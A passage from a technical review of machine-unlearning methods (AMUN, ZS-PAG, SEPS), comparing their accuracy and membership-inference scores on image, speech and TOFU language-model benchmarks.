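| Random labels | 95.54 | 92.17 | 51.33 | 100.00 | 94.45 | 61.85 |
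| Gradient ascent | 98.94 | 93.39 | 60.96 | 4.77 | 5.09 | 49.78 |
| SalUn | 96.25 | 93.06 | 50.88 | 100.00 | 94.47 | 61.09 |
| AMUN | 95.45 | 93.45 | 50.18 | 94.28 | 91.67 | 52.24 |

With the retain set, AMUN's attack score was 50.18 per cent and SalUn's was 0.7 points higher. This gap is small, since a method that forgot nothing would score about 64 per cent, the attack's success at telling retained images from unseen ones. AMUN's advantage was much larger without the retain set. Random labels and SalUn then seem to have changed the model very little, since it still classified every forgotten image correctly. Gradient ascent scored 49.78 per cent by destroying the model. AMUN scored 52.24 per cent and lost 2.7 points of test accuracy compared with retraining. When half of the data had to be forgotten, AMUN scored 49.99 per cent with the retain set and 52.60 per cent without it.

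RMIA is a stronger test than the older attack in the MixUnlearn experiments because it compares each image against reference models. But those reference models were trained normally, without AMUN. Hayes and colleagues' U-LiRA uses models that have undergone the same unlearning, so it could exploit traces that AMUN leaves. One possible trace is unusually high confidence in a wrong answer very close to a forgotten image.

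*The Unseen Threat* (2026) gives a reason to check the neighbourhoods of forgotten images. It tests models on slightly perturbed versions of these images and finds that several unlearning methods, including SCRUB, leave residual knowledge. A ten-step PGD attack can reveal this knowledge, but an attack on the unaltered images alone would miss it.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also found that FGSM worked less well than PGD for unlearning because its adversarial examples lie further from the originals. When deletion requests arrived in five batches, computing new adversarial examples after each batch worked slightly better than using those from the original model. This supports searching for adversarial examples against the current model.

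AMUN and MixUnlearn suit different unlearning requests. AMUN still trains on the forget set with its correct labels, which suits forgetting a random sample but would be the wrong target for forgetting a whole class.

### Adversarial stand-ins for missing data

An organisation may no longer have the retain set, or may not be allowed to use it. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ZS-PAG, that removes whole classes using only the trained model and the images to forget. It perturbs each of those images with PGD until the model assigns it to its second most likely class. The perturbed images then stand in for images of the remaining classes.

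The program does not train on these stand-ins as ordinary examples. It runs them through the original model and records the inputs that reach each layer. From these it computes a matrix S, whose columns describe the main directions in which the inputs vary. It then removes those directions from every update to the layer's weights w:

w ← w − ηP∇ℓ, with P = I − SSᵀ

where η is the step size and I the identity matrix. An input that lies entirely along the protected directions gets the same output from the layer as before.

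Suppose a layer receives (1, 0) for a retained image and (0.8, 0.6) for one to forget. A weight change of (0.8, 0.6) shifts the output by 1 for the image to forget and by 0.8 for the retained one. Protecting the retained image's direction reduces the change to (0, 0.6), which shifts the output by 0.36 for the image to forget and leaves the retained one unaffected. Forgetting is slower because the two images share the protected direction.

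The last part of the method chooses new labels for the forgotten images by estimating how training on each label would affect the stand-ins.

In an ablation on SVHN, training on random labels alone lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 95.52 to 80.41 per cent. Protecting the directions found with the adversarial images kept it at 95.01 per cent, while protecting random directions lowered it to 59.08 per cent. The benefit therefore comes from the information in the adversarial images, not just from restricting the updates.

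On CIFAR-100, with ten classes removed, ZS-PAG kept 75.54 per cent accuracy on the remaining classes, about the same as the retrained model's 75.36. The best other method without retained data scored 69.51. ZS-PAG did less well on the membership attack. With three SVHN classes removed, the attack scored 47.81 per cent against ZS-PAG and 39.38 against the retrained model. SalUn, which had access to the retain set, was closer to the retrained model at 40.82.

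The choice of attack made little difference to ZS-PAG's accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-10, which stayed between 84.46 and 85.49 per cent with PGD, FGSM and two other attacks. ZS-PAG needs only a rough sample of each neighbouring class, whereas AMUN needs the nearest adversarial example because it trains on that exact point.

*Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) applies a similar idea to speech recordings. It uses PGD to push each recording in the forget set towards chosen emotion labels, and trains on the results to limit the loss of other knowledge. Each attack begins from a different random perturbation, so even attacks with the same target produce varied examples.

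These methods support one part of the case for MixUnlearn, which is that artificial examples between the forget set and the remaining classes can protect a model. They create these examples by slightly perturbing forgotten images, without mixing in a second image.

### Two questions in one prompt

A related problem arises in language models when one prompt contains questions about both forgotten and retained knowledge. *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) studies this problem with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had learned the answers, and each method had to make it forget some of them.

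Their measure, also called SEPS, uses prompts that pair a forget question with a retain question, in both orders. It is the average score on the retain questions minus the average score on the forget questions, or zero if the difference is negative. A model scores 1 if it answers every retain question and no forget question, and 0 if it refuses everything.

Most existing methods scored close to zero on SEPS. With 1 per cent of the questions to forget, a method that pushes the model towards random answers scored 0.97 for forgetting on single questions but 0.04 on SEPS. Once a forget question appeared in the prompt, the model failed on the retain question too. Models taught to say "I don't know" had learned a pattern for single questions, and often refused the second of two retain questions.

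Jeung and colleagues' remedy is to train on combined prompts. The simpler version trains the model to answer "I don't know" to the forget question and give the true answer to the retain question. It scored 0.550 on SEPS, compared with 0.279 for the best existing method. The other version trains the model to give a uniform distribution over possible words for the forget question and to match the original model on the retain question. It scored 0.176, while comparable existing methods stayed below 0.1, but it did poorly when the forget question came first. Both versions also separated the two kinds of question better than most methods in prompts with up to eight questions, though performance on single questions fell slightly.

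Some of this gain is expected because the training prompts have the same form as the test prompts. The scores also reward refusal rather than similarity to a retrained model, which might well guess at an answer.

Combining questions in this way differs from mixup in what the model has to learn. A combined prompt keeps both questions whole, with no mixing ratio, and each question has its own correct response. The model learns to tell forgotten and retained material apart when they appear together. Mixup averages two inputs, which leaves neither intact, and in MixUnlearn the model must give a single output for a mixture of two images.

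Jeung and colleagues pair the questions without looking for hard combinations, so their results don't show whether adversarial mixup helps in language models. An adversarial version could search for the pairs and orders on which the model fails most often. It could also perturb the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues leave extending AMUN to language models as an open question.
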